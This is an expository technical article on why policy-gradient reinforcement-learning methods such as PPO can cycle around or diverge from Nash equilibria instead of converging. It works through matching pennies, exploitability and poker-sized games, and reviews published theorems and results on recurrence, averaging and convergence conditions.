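# Why policy-gradient reinforcement learning can fail to find equilibria in games as they grow

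## Games, equilibria and policy-gradient learners

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that adjust a policy, which assigns a probability to each action the agent can take. After each batch of experience, they raise the probability of actions that earned more than expected and lower the others. In a fixed environment, these updates move the policy toward higher expected reward. In a game, the policy that earns the most depends on what the other players do, and it can change during training because they may be learning too. Another possible target is the Nash equilibrium from game theory, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

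Researchers disagree about how well policy gradients find equilibria. For about a decade, most believed that the plain methods fail in games with hidden information, and they built specialized algorithms instead. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) challenged that view with a benchmark on which well-tuned policy gradients did at least as well as the specialized algorithms.

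### Games and their equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or poker between two people, one player's gain equals the other's loss. A general-sum game doesn't have this restriction, so the players may share some interests and clash over others.

Matching pennies is about the smallest zero-sum game in which players need to randomize. Two players each show a coin. The matcher wins a unit if the faces match, and the other player wins a unit if they differ. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) checks the four possible outcomes and finds that in each one, a player would do better by turning their coin over, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. The players need mixed strategies, which choose among actions at random with set probabilities. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. Rock-paper-scissors works the same way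 with three actions. Each action loses to one of the others, so none is best overall, and at equilibrium each player uses each action a third of the time.

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent. Against an opponent who shows heads 60% of the time, the matcher's best response is to show heads always. A player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so at least one best response is always a single action played every time. Against an opponent who shows heads exactly half the time, every strategy earns the matcher zero, so the matcher has no immediate reason to mix evenly. An even mix matters only because the opponent could exploit any other mix.

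The benefit of playing an equilibrium strategy depends on the type of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the player an expected payoff of at least the value of the game against any opponent. In matching pennies, that value is zero. General-sum games offer no such guarantee. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs Garrido-Merchán uses, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Cooperation is a dominated strategy, meaning that it does worse than some other strategy whatever the opponents do. The only equilibrium is for both players to defect, which leaves both worse off than if they had both cooperated.

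Players in a perfect-information game such as Go see the whole position and move in turn. Poker is an imperfect-information game because each player holds private cards. Rudolph and colleagues also include games with simultaneous moves, such as matching pennies, where neither player sees the other's coin before choosing. These games are analysed in terms of information states. An information state is everything one player knows at a decision point, including their own past actions and observations. (Game theorists usually say "information set", meaning the set of situations that the player cannot tell apart.) A policy for the game gives a probability distribution over actions at every information state. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that under perfect recall, where players never forget what they saw or did, a player loses nothing by randomising this way instead of over complete plans for the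 game.

Kuhn poker, a miniature game also named after Kuhn, recurs throughout this literature. The deck has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players antes one chip and gets one card, and there is one round of betting, with bets fixed at one chip. The first player may have to decide how to open and how to respond to a bet after checking. Each decision can arise with any of the three cards, which makes six information states. The second player also has six, for twelve in all. With two actions at each information state, a player has $2^6 = 64$ complete deterministic plans. Garrido-Merchán solves the game and gets a value of $-1/18$ chips per hand for the first player. Equilibrium play can involve bluffing, where the first player sometimes bets the jack, which always loses at a showdown. How often they do this is tied to how often they bet the king.

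### Exploitability

The standard measure of distance from equilibrium is exploitability, what best-responding opponents gain on average over the players. For $n$ players with joint policy $\pi$, where $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies, the formula in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) is

$$e(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{\pi_i'}u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\Big].$$

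Each bracketed term is the amount one player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies fixed. These terms are never negative, and they are all zero if and only if the players are at a Nash equilibrium.

Matching pennies shows the formula at work. Let the matcher play heads with probability $1/2+x$ and the opponent with probability $1/2+y$. The matcher's expected payoff comes to $4xy$ and the opponent's to $-4xy$. A matcher who knew $y$ would always show the opponent's likelier face and earn $2|y|$; an opponent who knew $x$ would earn $2|x|$ by the reverse choice. The two possible gains are therefore $2|y|-4xy$ and $2|x|+4xy$. The $4xy$ terms cancel in the sum, and half of what remains is

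$$e=|x|+|y|.$$

If one player shows heads 60% of the time and the other mixes evenly, exploitability is 0.1. If each player always shows a single face, it is 1, the maximum. In every two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs that the two policies earn against each other cancel in the same way, so they drop out of the calculation. Those payoffs are a poor guide to exploitability anyway, because two copies of one policy playing rock-paper-scissors average zero whether the policy mixes evenly or always plays rock.

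Some works report the sum over the players instead of the average, and call it NashConv or, as in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the duality gap. For two players, the sum is twice the value from the formula above.

### The policy gradient and PPO

A policy gradient is a method that adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction estimated to raise expected reward. The parameters $\theta$ are usually the weights of a neural network. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the commonest estimator of that direction as

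$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big].$$

The average is over sampled moments $t$ of play. At each moment, $s_t$ is what the agent knew (in a game, its information state), $a_t$ is the action it took, and the advantage $\hat A_t$ is an estimate, from sampled play, of how much better that action is than the policy's average. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction of weight change that makes the action more likely. The update moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

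Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors plays each action with equal probability against an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other two actions a quarter of the time each. Rock earns 0 on average, paper $+0.25$ and scissors $-0.25$, and since the learner's overall average is 0, these are also the true advantages. If the policy stores one adjustable score per action and turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, the expected update to each score is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage, and it does not account for what the opponent might do next. The score for paper therefore rises, the score for scissors falls by the same amount, and the score for rock does not change.

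Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy. Schulman and colleagues designed it because repeated plain gradient steps on the same batch of data often made destructively large changes to the policy.

It begins by running several copies of the current policy, with parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$, in parallel for a fixed number of time steps and recording their observations, actions and rewards.

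Next comes the advantage estimate for each recorded action. A second learned function, the value function $V$, predicts the reward still to come from a given situation. The surprise at one step is $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, where $r_t$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and the estimate adds up the surprises from that step on:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

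In a card game that pays out only at the end, every temporal-difference error except the last is a change in the value function's forecast. When $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, and the advantage estimate is the final payoff minus the initial forecast. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the estimate depend more on the forecasts and less on how one particular hand turned out.

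Then PPO updates the policy, going over the same batch several times in small pieces. It measures each change by a ratio $w_t$: the action's probability under the new parameters, divided by its probability under $\theta_{\text{old}}$. The objective to be maximised, $L^{\text{CLIP}}$, is the average over the batch of

$$\min(w_t,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\ \text{ if }\hat A_t\ge 0,\qquad \max(w_t,\,1-\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

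With $\epsilon=0.2$, if an action had probability 0.30, this objective gives no further benefit for raising it above 0.36 when the action turned out well, or for lowering it below 0.24 when it turned out badly. Clipping does not apply to changes in the wrong direction. If an update has lowered a good action's probability to 0.20, the objective includes the full decrease, and the gradient pushes the probability back up. Probabilities can still overshoot the thresholds, because clipping only removes the incentive to cross them.

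The last component is the entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. The full objective is $L^{\text{CLIP}}-c_1L^{\text{VF}}+c_2S$, where $L^{\text{VF}}$ is the value function's squared error and $S=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$ is the policy's entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Schulman and colleagues included the bonus to keep the agent exploring. In games, it can also be read as regularisation, a penalty that pulls the policy toward a chosen reference policy. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. With $m$ actions, the policy's divergence from the uniform policy equals $\log m-S$, so an entropy bonus regularises the policy toward uniform play.

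PPO's original tests involved no strategic interaction. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82. Without clipping, the average was $-0.39$, largely because one robot ended training with a score far below that of a random policy. None of these runs used an entropy bonus.

### Several learners at once

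The simplest way to apply PPO to a game is independent learning, in which each agent updates from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of the environment. In independent PPO, as *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) describes it, each agent has its own policy, value function and clipped objective, and computes advantages only from its own observations and rewards.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *NashPG* that if the opponent's strategy stays fixed, the game reduces to a single-agent problem with partly hidden state, and any single-agent method applies. Garrido-Merchán accepts this reduction for a fixed opponent but rejects it for training in which all the agents change at once. Each agent is then improving against an opponent whose strategy is also changing, and policies trained this way can cycle around an equilibrium without settling on it.

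In self-play, a learner trains against current or past copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of self-play through Go, chess, poker and video games. When the opponent is a current copy, one neural network often plays both seats, and its observation indicates which seat it occupies. Rudolph and colleagues trained their PPO agents with a single network for both players.

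The main alternatives come from algorithms that predate deep learning and are proven to converge in two-player zero-sum games. Fictitious play repeatedly computes a best response to the average of all previous policies. Double oracle keeps a pool of strategies, solves the game restricted to those strategies, and adds to the pool a best response to that solution. Counterfactual regret minimization tracks, separately at each information state, how much better each action would have done than the actual play, and shifts probability toward the actions with the most accumulated regret.

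Fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimization are guaranteed to converge in the average iterate, the average of all policies held during training, and double oracle in a mixture over its pool. These guarantees generally do not cover the last iterate, the policy at the end of training. For example, a learner that plays only rock, then only paper, then only scissors, for equally long periods, has the equilibrium as its average policy but is completely exploitable at every moment. Policies stored as tables of probabilities are easy to average, but neural networks are harder. The options are to store many old networks and pick one at random before each game, or to train another network to imitate the mixture. PPO users normally deploy the last iterate, so its exploitability is what matters to them.

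### What makes a game large

According to Johanson's *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013), the most common measure of a game's size is the number of game states, which are all the possible sequences of actions and chance events as seen by an observer with full information. For imperfect-information games, the table below instead counts information states, because a strategy can depend only on what its player knows. The Kuhn poker count is Garrido-Merchán's, given above. The figure for Leduc poker, which has a six-card deck and two rounds of betting, comes from *StratFormer* (2026). The tic-tac-toe figures come from Rudolph and colleagues. For two-player ("heads-up") Texas hold'em, Johanson gives exact counts, and Yu and colleagues give a lower bound for a simplified version.

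| Game | Information states | What the players face |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | Three cards, one round of betting |
| Leduc poker | 936 | Six cards, two rounds, one public card |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 5.99 million | Opponent's marks hidden; a player who picks an occupied square picks again |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.31 million | The same, but picking an occupied square costs the turn |
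| Limit hold'em | $3.2\times10^{14}$ | Full deck, fixed bet sizes |
| No-limit hold'em, simplified | at least $1.3\times10^{20}$ | Full deck, 16 actions per decision |
| No-limit hold'em, competition rules | $6.4\times10^{161}$ | Full deck, any whole-dollar bet up to 20,000 |

The number of information states determines how much a policy has to specify. In a small game, a learner meets the same few situations repeatedly and needs precisely the right probabilities in each to reach low exploitability, whereas in a large game it must play well in situations it has never met. A run of ten million steps, the length Rudolph and colleagues used, is too short to visit every information state of abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe even once. The number of information states does not measure how subtle the right play is. Dark hex, in which players try to connect opposite edges without seeing each other's pieces,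 has 6.07 million information states on a three-by-three board, yet Rudolph and colleagues give a deterministic strategy with which the first player always wins. Leduc poker is thousands of times smaller but still requires careful mixing.

The number of actions at each decision is distinct from the number of information states, but it affects it. In 2010 the Annual Computer Poker Competition raised its no-limit stakes from blinds of 1 and 2 dollars with stacks of 400 to blinds of 50 and 100 with stacks of 20,000. The cards and the ratio of stack to blinds stayed the same, but players could bet in finer steps, which increased the number of information states from about $10^{48}$ to more than $10^{161}$ by Johanson's count. With more actions, a policy-gradient learner has to estimate more probabilities from the same amount of play.

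Each additional player multiplies the number of joint actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of ten agents with five actions each, who have $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions. An independent learner still chooses among only five actions, but the payoff of each depends on which of nearly two million combinations the other nine agents play. With three or more players, equilibrium strategies also lose the guarantee they have in two-player zero-sum games, even if the payoffs still sum to zero.

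Longer games are also harder to explore. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, point to video games such as StarCraft, where long stretches of coordinated movement separate a few strategic choices. To study this problem in isolation, they took small games, including Kuhn poker, and replaced each decision with a walk across a grid to the square that represents the intended action. The underlying strategic problem is unchanged, and exploitability is still easy to compute. But a learner that starts with random moves must now find whole paths by chance before it can learn the value of a bet, and the probability of making a particular sequence of ten moves in four directions is about one in a million.

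Finally, games differ in the share of their strategies that are worth playing. Lanier and colleagues also added a forfeit option to every decision in their test games, which enlarges the game without adding anything a sensible player would do. Folding when there is no bet to answer is a similar option in hold'em, and Johanson leaves it out of his limit-game counts because checking or calling dominates it. Many of the extra bets in the no-limit game are scarcely more useful. He sees little benefit in distinguishing a 99-dollar bet from a 101-dollar one when players have 20,000 dollars left to bet. Adding such actions can enlarge a game enormously while hardly changing its equilibrium, but the learner starts out giving every action some probability and has to find out from samples which ones to drop.

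## Why simultaneous updates circle the equilibrium

Matching pennies is simple enough that we can work out the policy gradients by hand. As before, the matcher plays heads with probability $1/2+x$ and the opponent with probability $1/2+y$, so their expected payoffs are $4xy$ and $-4xy$. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are the parameters and both players know their gradients exactly. The method still fails to find the equilibrium, even with no neural network, no sampling noise and only one decision per player.

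The matcher's payoff changes with $x$ at the rate $4y$, and the opponent's changes with $y$ at the rate $-4x$. If both players take a gradient step of size $h$ at the same moment, they arrive at

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+4hy,\qquad y_{\text{new}}=y-4hx.$$

When we square these and add them, the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{\text{new}}^2+y_{\text{new}}^2=(1+16h^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+16h^2}$, whatever the players' current strategies. At $h=0.05$, the distance grows by about 2% a step and doubles in about 35 steps. Each step also moves the players' strategies about 11 degrees around the equilibrium, so a full lap takes about 32 steps. The table shows one lap, starting with the matcher showing heads 60% of the time and the opponent showing heads half the time.

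| Step | Matcher shows heads | Opponent shows heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 0.100 |
| 8 | 49.9% | 38.3% | 0.118 |
| 16 | 36.3% | 50.2% | 0.139 |
| 24 | 50.4% | 66.0% | 0.164 |
| 32 | 68.7% | 49.4% | 0.193 |

At first the matcher favours heads, so the opponent shifts toward tails. By the time the matcher is back at an even mix, the opponent clearly favours tails, so the matcher keeps moving past the even mix toward tails to exploit that bias. Each player's gradient depends only on the other player's current bias, and the joint step is always at right angles to the line back to the equilibrium. Over the lap in the table, the matcher wins an average of only 0.004 a round, while exploitability nearly doubles.

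After 86 steps, the opponent's probability of heads reaches 1. If the players clip their probabilities to the range 0 to 1 from then on, they keep circling near the edge of the square of possible strategies, and exploitability never falls below 0.5 again.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. Each lap multiplies the players' distance from the equilibrium by roughly $e^{4\pi h}$, so at $h=0.005$ the distance grows by about 6.5% per lap of about 314 steps. Shrinking the step size during training doesn't bring the players back either, because every step still multiplies the distance by more than 1. If the step size falls like $1/t$, the distance eventually levels off and the players keep circling farther out than they began. If it falls like $1/\sqrt t$, they still reach the edge.

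PPO's clipping doesn't help in principle. On the first pass over a batch, the probability ratio is 1 and the clip is inactive, so without an entropy bonus PPO starts with an ordinary policy-gradient step. Later the clip limits how far the policy moves, but in this game no step size is small enough to make the policies spiral inward.

### Taking turns

*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains the outward drift geometrically. If the players could adjust continuously, they would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. A step of finite length instead follows the tangent to that circle, so it ends outside the circle, farther from the equilibrium.

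The drift disappears if the players take turns. The matcher updates first and the opponent then responds to the matcher's new strategy, so that $y_{\text{new}}=y-4hx_{\text{new}}$. The quantity $x^2+y^2+4hxy$ then stays exactly the same from one round to the next. For $h$ below $1/2$ its level curves are ellipses, so the players go round a fixed ellipse. From the start in the table, with $h=0.05$, their distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.095 and 0.105. Bailey and colleagues prove the general version of this result for players whose strategies are unbounded. This applies to matching pennies as long as the probabilities don't reach 0 or 1.

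So the order of updates determines whether the players spiral outward or orbit the equilibrium, but neither order brings them closer to it. To converge, they need a method that turns their steps inward. Extragradient methods take a trial step, then update using the gradient at the point it reaches. Optimistic methods extrapolate from the last two gradients, which amounts to forecasting how the opponent's strategy will change. Regularisation adds a direct pull toward a reference policy.

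### Softmax policies move differently

In games with discrete actions, PPO policies usually use softmax scores, and the natural comparison is with multiplicative weights, an older learning rule also known as Hedge. After each round it adds to every action's score the step size times the payoff that the action would have earned. The scores are running totals, and the actions with the best record get most of the probability. As the step size goes to zero, multiplicative weights turns into the replicator dynamics, a model of natural selection from evolutionary biology:

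$$\dot\pi(a)=\pi(a)\,[u(a)-\bar u].$$

Here $u(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's current strategy and $\bar u$ is the policy's average payoff. Actions that do better than average gain probability in proportion to the probability they already have.

Softmax policy gradient looks almost the same, but Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, trace an important difference to the action's probability, which scales each update as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example. With $\eta$ for the step size and $s(a)$ for an action's score, the two rules change the scores by

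$$\Delta s(a)=\eta\,[u(a)-\bar u]\quad\text{(multiplicative weights)},\qquad \Delta s(a)=\eta\,\pi(a)\,[u(a)-\bar u]\quad\text{(softmax policy gradient)}.$$

(Subtracting $\bar u$ makes no difference to multiplicative weights, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output.) The factor $\pi(a)$ comes from differentiating through the softmax. Because of this factor, the score of an action the policy rarely takes hardly changes, however good the action has become.

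The delay can be long. Suppose a learner chooses between two actions, and the one with the higher payoff, by one unit, currently has a probability of 1%. For small $\eta$, multiplicative weights raises that probability to 50% in about $4.6/\eta$ steps, and softmax policy gradient in about $54/\eta$. From a starting probability of 0.1%, the figures are $6.9/\eta$ and $506/\eta$. This may do little harm in a fixed environment, where an action seldom becomes good after the learner has dropped it, but in a game that happens each time play circles the equilibrium.

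Hennes and colleagues tested this in matching pennies against a scripted opponent that shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They measured regret, which is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned than the learner did. Multiplicative weights had nearly constant regret however long the game lasted. The regret of softmax policy gradient grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so its regret per round still shrank as the game got longer. Then they gave the learner a third action that forfeits the round. The results for multiplicative weights didn't change, but the regret of softmax policy gradient now grew in proportion to the length of the game, even with the step size tuned for each length.

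The forfeit action harms learning when the opponent switches. At that point the learner shows heads almost always and loses almost every round, so its average payoff is close to $-1$. Heads is therefore barely worse than average, and its score barely falls. The score for tails barely rises because tails has almost no probability. Forfeiting also earns $-1$, which is now close to the average, so its score almost stops falling too.

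Their remedy, which they call NeuRD, leaves out the factor $\pi(a)$ and otherwise keeps the policy-gradient machinery. With a table of scores for each information state, it got closer to equilibrium in Leduc poker than softmax policy gradient did, and approached it faster. With neural networks, it did better in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and a hidden-bid card game, in runs where the experimenters reversed all the rewards partway through. These tests favored NeuRD because it adapts quickly to sudden changes. However, leaving out $\pi(a)$ gives NeuRD's sampled updates higher variance. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that a learner which sees only the payoff of the action it took must divide by that action's probability to get an unbiased estimate. In softmax policy gradient, the factor $\pi(a)$ cancels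 this division, but NeuRD has no such factor.

### Recurrence, divergence and chaos

A series of theorems shows that the behaviour seen in matching pennies occurs throughout two-player zero-sum games, at least for multiplicative weights and related algorithms. These algorithms form a family called "follow the regularised leader". Each one plays the strategy that maximises total payoff so far minus a penalty, which keeps the strategy from jumping to a single action. Different penalties give different algorithms, and an entropy penalty gives multiplicative weights.

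Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that, in continuous time, the whole family is Poincaré recurrent in any two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, one in which both players use all their actions. This means that from almost every starting point, the players return arbitrarily close to where they began infinitely often, so they can't converge to any other point.

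The proof relies on two facts. The first is that a cloud of starting points in the space of scores can change shape as the points move but keeps its volume, because the payoffs to a player's actions depend only on the opponent's strategy. The cloud therefore can't shrink to a point. The second is that a conserved quantity keeps the differences between scores bounded. For the replicator dynamics, this quantity amounts to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the players' policies from the equilibrium, summed over both players. In matching pennies, this makes $(1/4-x^2)(1/4-y^2)$ constant, and its level curves are closed loops around the centre. Motion that preserves volume and stays bounded must be recurrent, by a theorem Poincaré published in 1890 in his work on the motion of three bodies under gravity.

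If no equilibrium uses every action, the learners first abandon the actions that appear in no equilibrium, then move among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is deterministic.

Real algorithms take finite steps, which makes the outcome worse. In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved that when the game has an interior equilibrium, the divergence from it grows and the last iterate moves toward the boundary, where some probabilities approach zero. The result also holds when players use different step sizes, decreasing step sizes, or different members of the family.

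These theorems don't cover softmax policy gradient, because the factor $\pi(a)$ takes it outside the family, but the same result holds in matching pennies. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be each player's score for heads minus their score for tails. In continuous time, softmax policy gradient keeps $\cosh d_1+\cosh d_2$ constant, so the players again follow closed loops. Because this function is strictly convex, a straight step along the tangent to one of its level curves lands on a higher one. Simultaneous softmax policy gradient with exact gradients therefore moves outward from every starting point except the equilibrium, at any step size.

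Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, showed that multiplicative weights is also chaotic in zero-sum games, apart from trivial ones in which each player has a dominant strategy. They found that finite steps make the volume of the cloud of starting points grow exponentially for as long as all the probabilities stay above some fixed level. In matching pennies, each step multiplies the volume by about $1+\eta^2(1-4x^2)(1-4y^2)$. At $\eta=0.1$ this is growth of about 1% a step near the centre, falling toward zero at the edge. A cloud whose volume grows exponentially must contain points that move apart exponentially fast. The time for a tiny gap to double is at most of the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps, so halving the step size quadruples this bound. Two training runs that differ by a rounding error can end up at quite different places on the orbit,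 and the state of one run after a million steps may be little help in predicting another's.

These results are hard to apply directly to PPO in poker because the theorems assume exact payoffs and one decision per player. Poker fits that format if each player chooses a complete plan at the outset, but a policy-gradient learner adjusts its probabilities at each information state, and because these share a network, an adjustment at one state can change the probabilities at others. The theorems still rule out any general argument that learners who each improve against the other will reach an equilibrium, since that argument would also have to hold in the simplest games, which the theorems cover.

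### Why the average can converge when the last policy does not

When the players' policies circle the equilibrium, their average lies near it. In the lap from the table, the average of the first 32 policies shows heads 50.1% of the time for the matcher and 51.4% for the opponent. This average iterate has an exploitability of 0.015, compared with 0.193 for the players' policies at step 32.

Regret gives the exact connection. Suppose two players with total regrets $R_1$ and $R_2$ after $T$ rounds of a zero-sum matrix game switch to their average strategies. The payoffs they actually earned cancel, and the exploitability of the averages is

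$$e(\bar\pi)=\frac{R_1+R_2}{2T}.$$

If each player's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average iterate converges to equilibrium, but the last iterate can be anywhere. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019), Bailey and Piliouras proved that simultaneous gradient steps of any fixed size have regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds in zero-sum games with two actions each. So in matching pennies, the players' average strategies converge even when the players are stuck at the edge of the square. Bailey and colleagues showed that with alternating updates, regret stays bounded whatever the opponent does.

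The average strategy under softmax policy gradient doesn't reliably converge to the equilibrium. Hennes and colleagues changed rock-paper-scissors so that rock beating scissors is worth three units instead of one, which moves the equilibrium to 20% rock, 60% paper and 20% scissors. The average strategy converged to this equilibrium under the replicator dynamics but settled elsewhere under softmax policy gradient. The reason is again the factor $\pi(a)$. Under multiplicative weights, an action's score is the sum of its past payoffs. If the differences between scores stay bounded as the number of rounds grows, all actions must have had nearly the same average payoff, so the opponent's average strategy leaves the player indifferent. Softmax policy gradient weights each payoff by the action's probability at the time, so bounded scores no longer imply anything about the unweighted averages.

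Even where the average policy converges, it can be hard to compute. In a game with several decisions, averaging the action probabilities at each information state with equal weights gives the wrong policy. Suppose one old policy reaches a certain decision in 90% of games and always bets there, while another reaches it in 10% of games and never bets. A player who picks one of the two at random before each game will bet in 90% of the cases where that decision comes up, rather than the 50% that equal weights would give. The average therefore has to weight each policy by how often its own actions lead to the decision. A table can store these weighted sums, but averaging the parameters of two neural networks doesn't average their policies. Two networks can compute the same policy with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their parameters may then produce an unrelated policy.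 Hennes and colleagues avoided the problem in their neural-network experiments by using entropy regularisation to make the last iterate converge.

### Where policy gradients do converge

Some games don't have this circular structure. In a potential game, whenever one player changes strategy alone, the change in that player's payoff equals the change in a single function, called the potential, which is the same for all players. The players' separate gradient steps then combine into one step that increases the potential, so they can't keep improving and return to where they started. The simplest example is a game in which all players receive the same reward. Matching pennies has no potential. From any outcome, the losing player can turn their coin over and gain 2. After four such moves the coins are back where they started, but a potential would have to be 8 higher than it was, which is impossible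 for the same outcome.

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the positive results to some games with hidden information. It proves that agents who see only their own observations and actions, and don't communicate, can reach an approximate equilibrium without the resources needed growing exponentially in the number of players. The strict conditions are that no agent's actions affect another agent's state, although they may affect its rewards, and that old observations quickly lose importance. Several transmitters sharing a radio channel can meet these conditions, but poker doesn't. The theorem also gives no guarantee for PPO, because it covers a purpose-built algorithm that estimates a model of the game.

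Policy gradients also converge near a strict equilibrium, in which any player who alone changes strategy does worse. The equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is strict. With the payoffs given earlier, defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so both players' gradients always point toward defection. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) generalises this to games with many states, any number of players and gradients estimated from sampled play. It shows that learners who start close enough to an equilibrium converge to it with high probability if, everywhere close to the equilibrium, their combined gradient has a component pointing back toward it. If the equilibrium is strict, a variant of the method that adjusts action probabilities directly reaches it in a finite number of updates.

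A mixed equilibrium in a one-shot game can't meet this condition. A player who randomises at equilibrium must be indifferent among the actions they mix, or they would drop the worse ones. If only that player shifts probability between those actions, their payoff stays the same, so their gradient doesn't push them back. In matching pennies the inward component is $4xy-4xy=0$ at every point, so the update is always at a right angle to the direction of the equilibrium, as derived above. The type of equilibrium is therefore a better guide to whether learners will converge than the size of the game. Learners may easily reach a strict equilibrium in a large game if they start close enough, but they fail to reach an equilibrium that is an even mix of just two actions.

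### Equilibria that repel the learners

In general-sum games the outcome can be worse than circling. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, studied a class of games from control theory in which several players steer one system. The system's next state is a linear function of its current state and all the players' controls. Each player tries to minimize a loss that is quadratic in the state and their own control, and does so by learning a matrix that maps the state to their control. With a single player, policy gradient solves this problem reliably.

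With several players, the gradients all vanish only at a Nash equilibrium, so the players can't stop anywhere else. But the equilibrium may be a saddle point of the learning dynamics, which attracts the joint strategy along some directions and repels it along others. The starting points from which players reach a saddle form a set of zero volume, so players who start at random, even very close to the equilibrium, will almost surely move away from it, however small their steps are.

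To estimate how common games with an equilibrium that policy gradient avoids are, Mazumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 random two-player systems for each of many settings of the costs and controls. The share of such games ranged from zero, throughout one family of settings, to about 25%, so the frequency depends heavily on how one samples. They then ran policy gradient on two of these games from starting points within 0.25 of the equilibrium. Both times the players left the equilibrium's neighbourhood and ended up in a repeating cycle. The average iterate missed the equilibrium too, so averaging, the usual remedy for zero-sum games, fails here.

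Zero-sum games of this linear-quadratic type don't have this problem. When one player's cost is the other's gain, the players' strategies have equal and opposite effects on each other's gradients. These effects can rotate the joint strategy around the equilibrium but can't push it away, and the curvature of each player's own cost can only pull it closer. Matching pennies has the rotation but no curvature, because each player's payoff is linear in their own probabilities.

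### PPO in small matrix games

In the early 2000s, well before PPO existed, Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed a rule to stop this cycling. Under the rule, called "win or learn fast", a player uses a small step size when winning and a large one when losing. A player counts as winning if their current strategy earns more against the current opponent than an equilibrium strategy would.

The rule works in matching pennies because the matcher is winning, meaning $4xy$ is positive, exactly when $x$ is moving away from zero. The opponent is winning when $4xy$ is negative, which is also when $y$ is moving away from zero. Each player therefore takes small steps away from the equilibrium and large steps back. If the losing step is twice the winning step and both are small, each lap cuts the distance from the equilibrium to about a quarter. To judge exactly whether it is winning, a learner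 would already need to know an equilibrium strategy, so the practical version uses the learner's own average strategy instead. In 2019 Dino Ratcliffe, Katja Hofmann and Sam Devlin built the rule into PPO as WoLF-PPO and tested it on small games with mixed equilibria.

In *NePPO*, Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) ran independent PPO on a family of two-player games with two actions per player, whose payoffs depend on a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=1$ the game is exactly matching pennies. The table gives the most either player could gain by deviating at the end of training. The equilibria follow from the payoffs.

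| $\alpha$ | Equilibrium | Independent PPO | NePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Deterministic and strict | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | Player 1 deterministic, player 2 indifferent | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.4 | Mixed: second action 43% and 85% | Did not converge | 0.036 |
| 0.6 | Mixed: second action 48% and 64% | Did not converge | 0.052 |
| 0.8 | Mixed: second action 49% and 55% | Did not converge | 0.034 |
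| 1.0 | Mixed: 50% and 50% | 0.011 | 0.000 |

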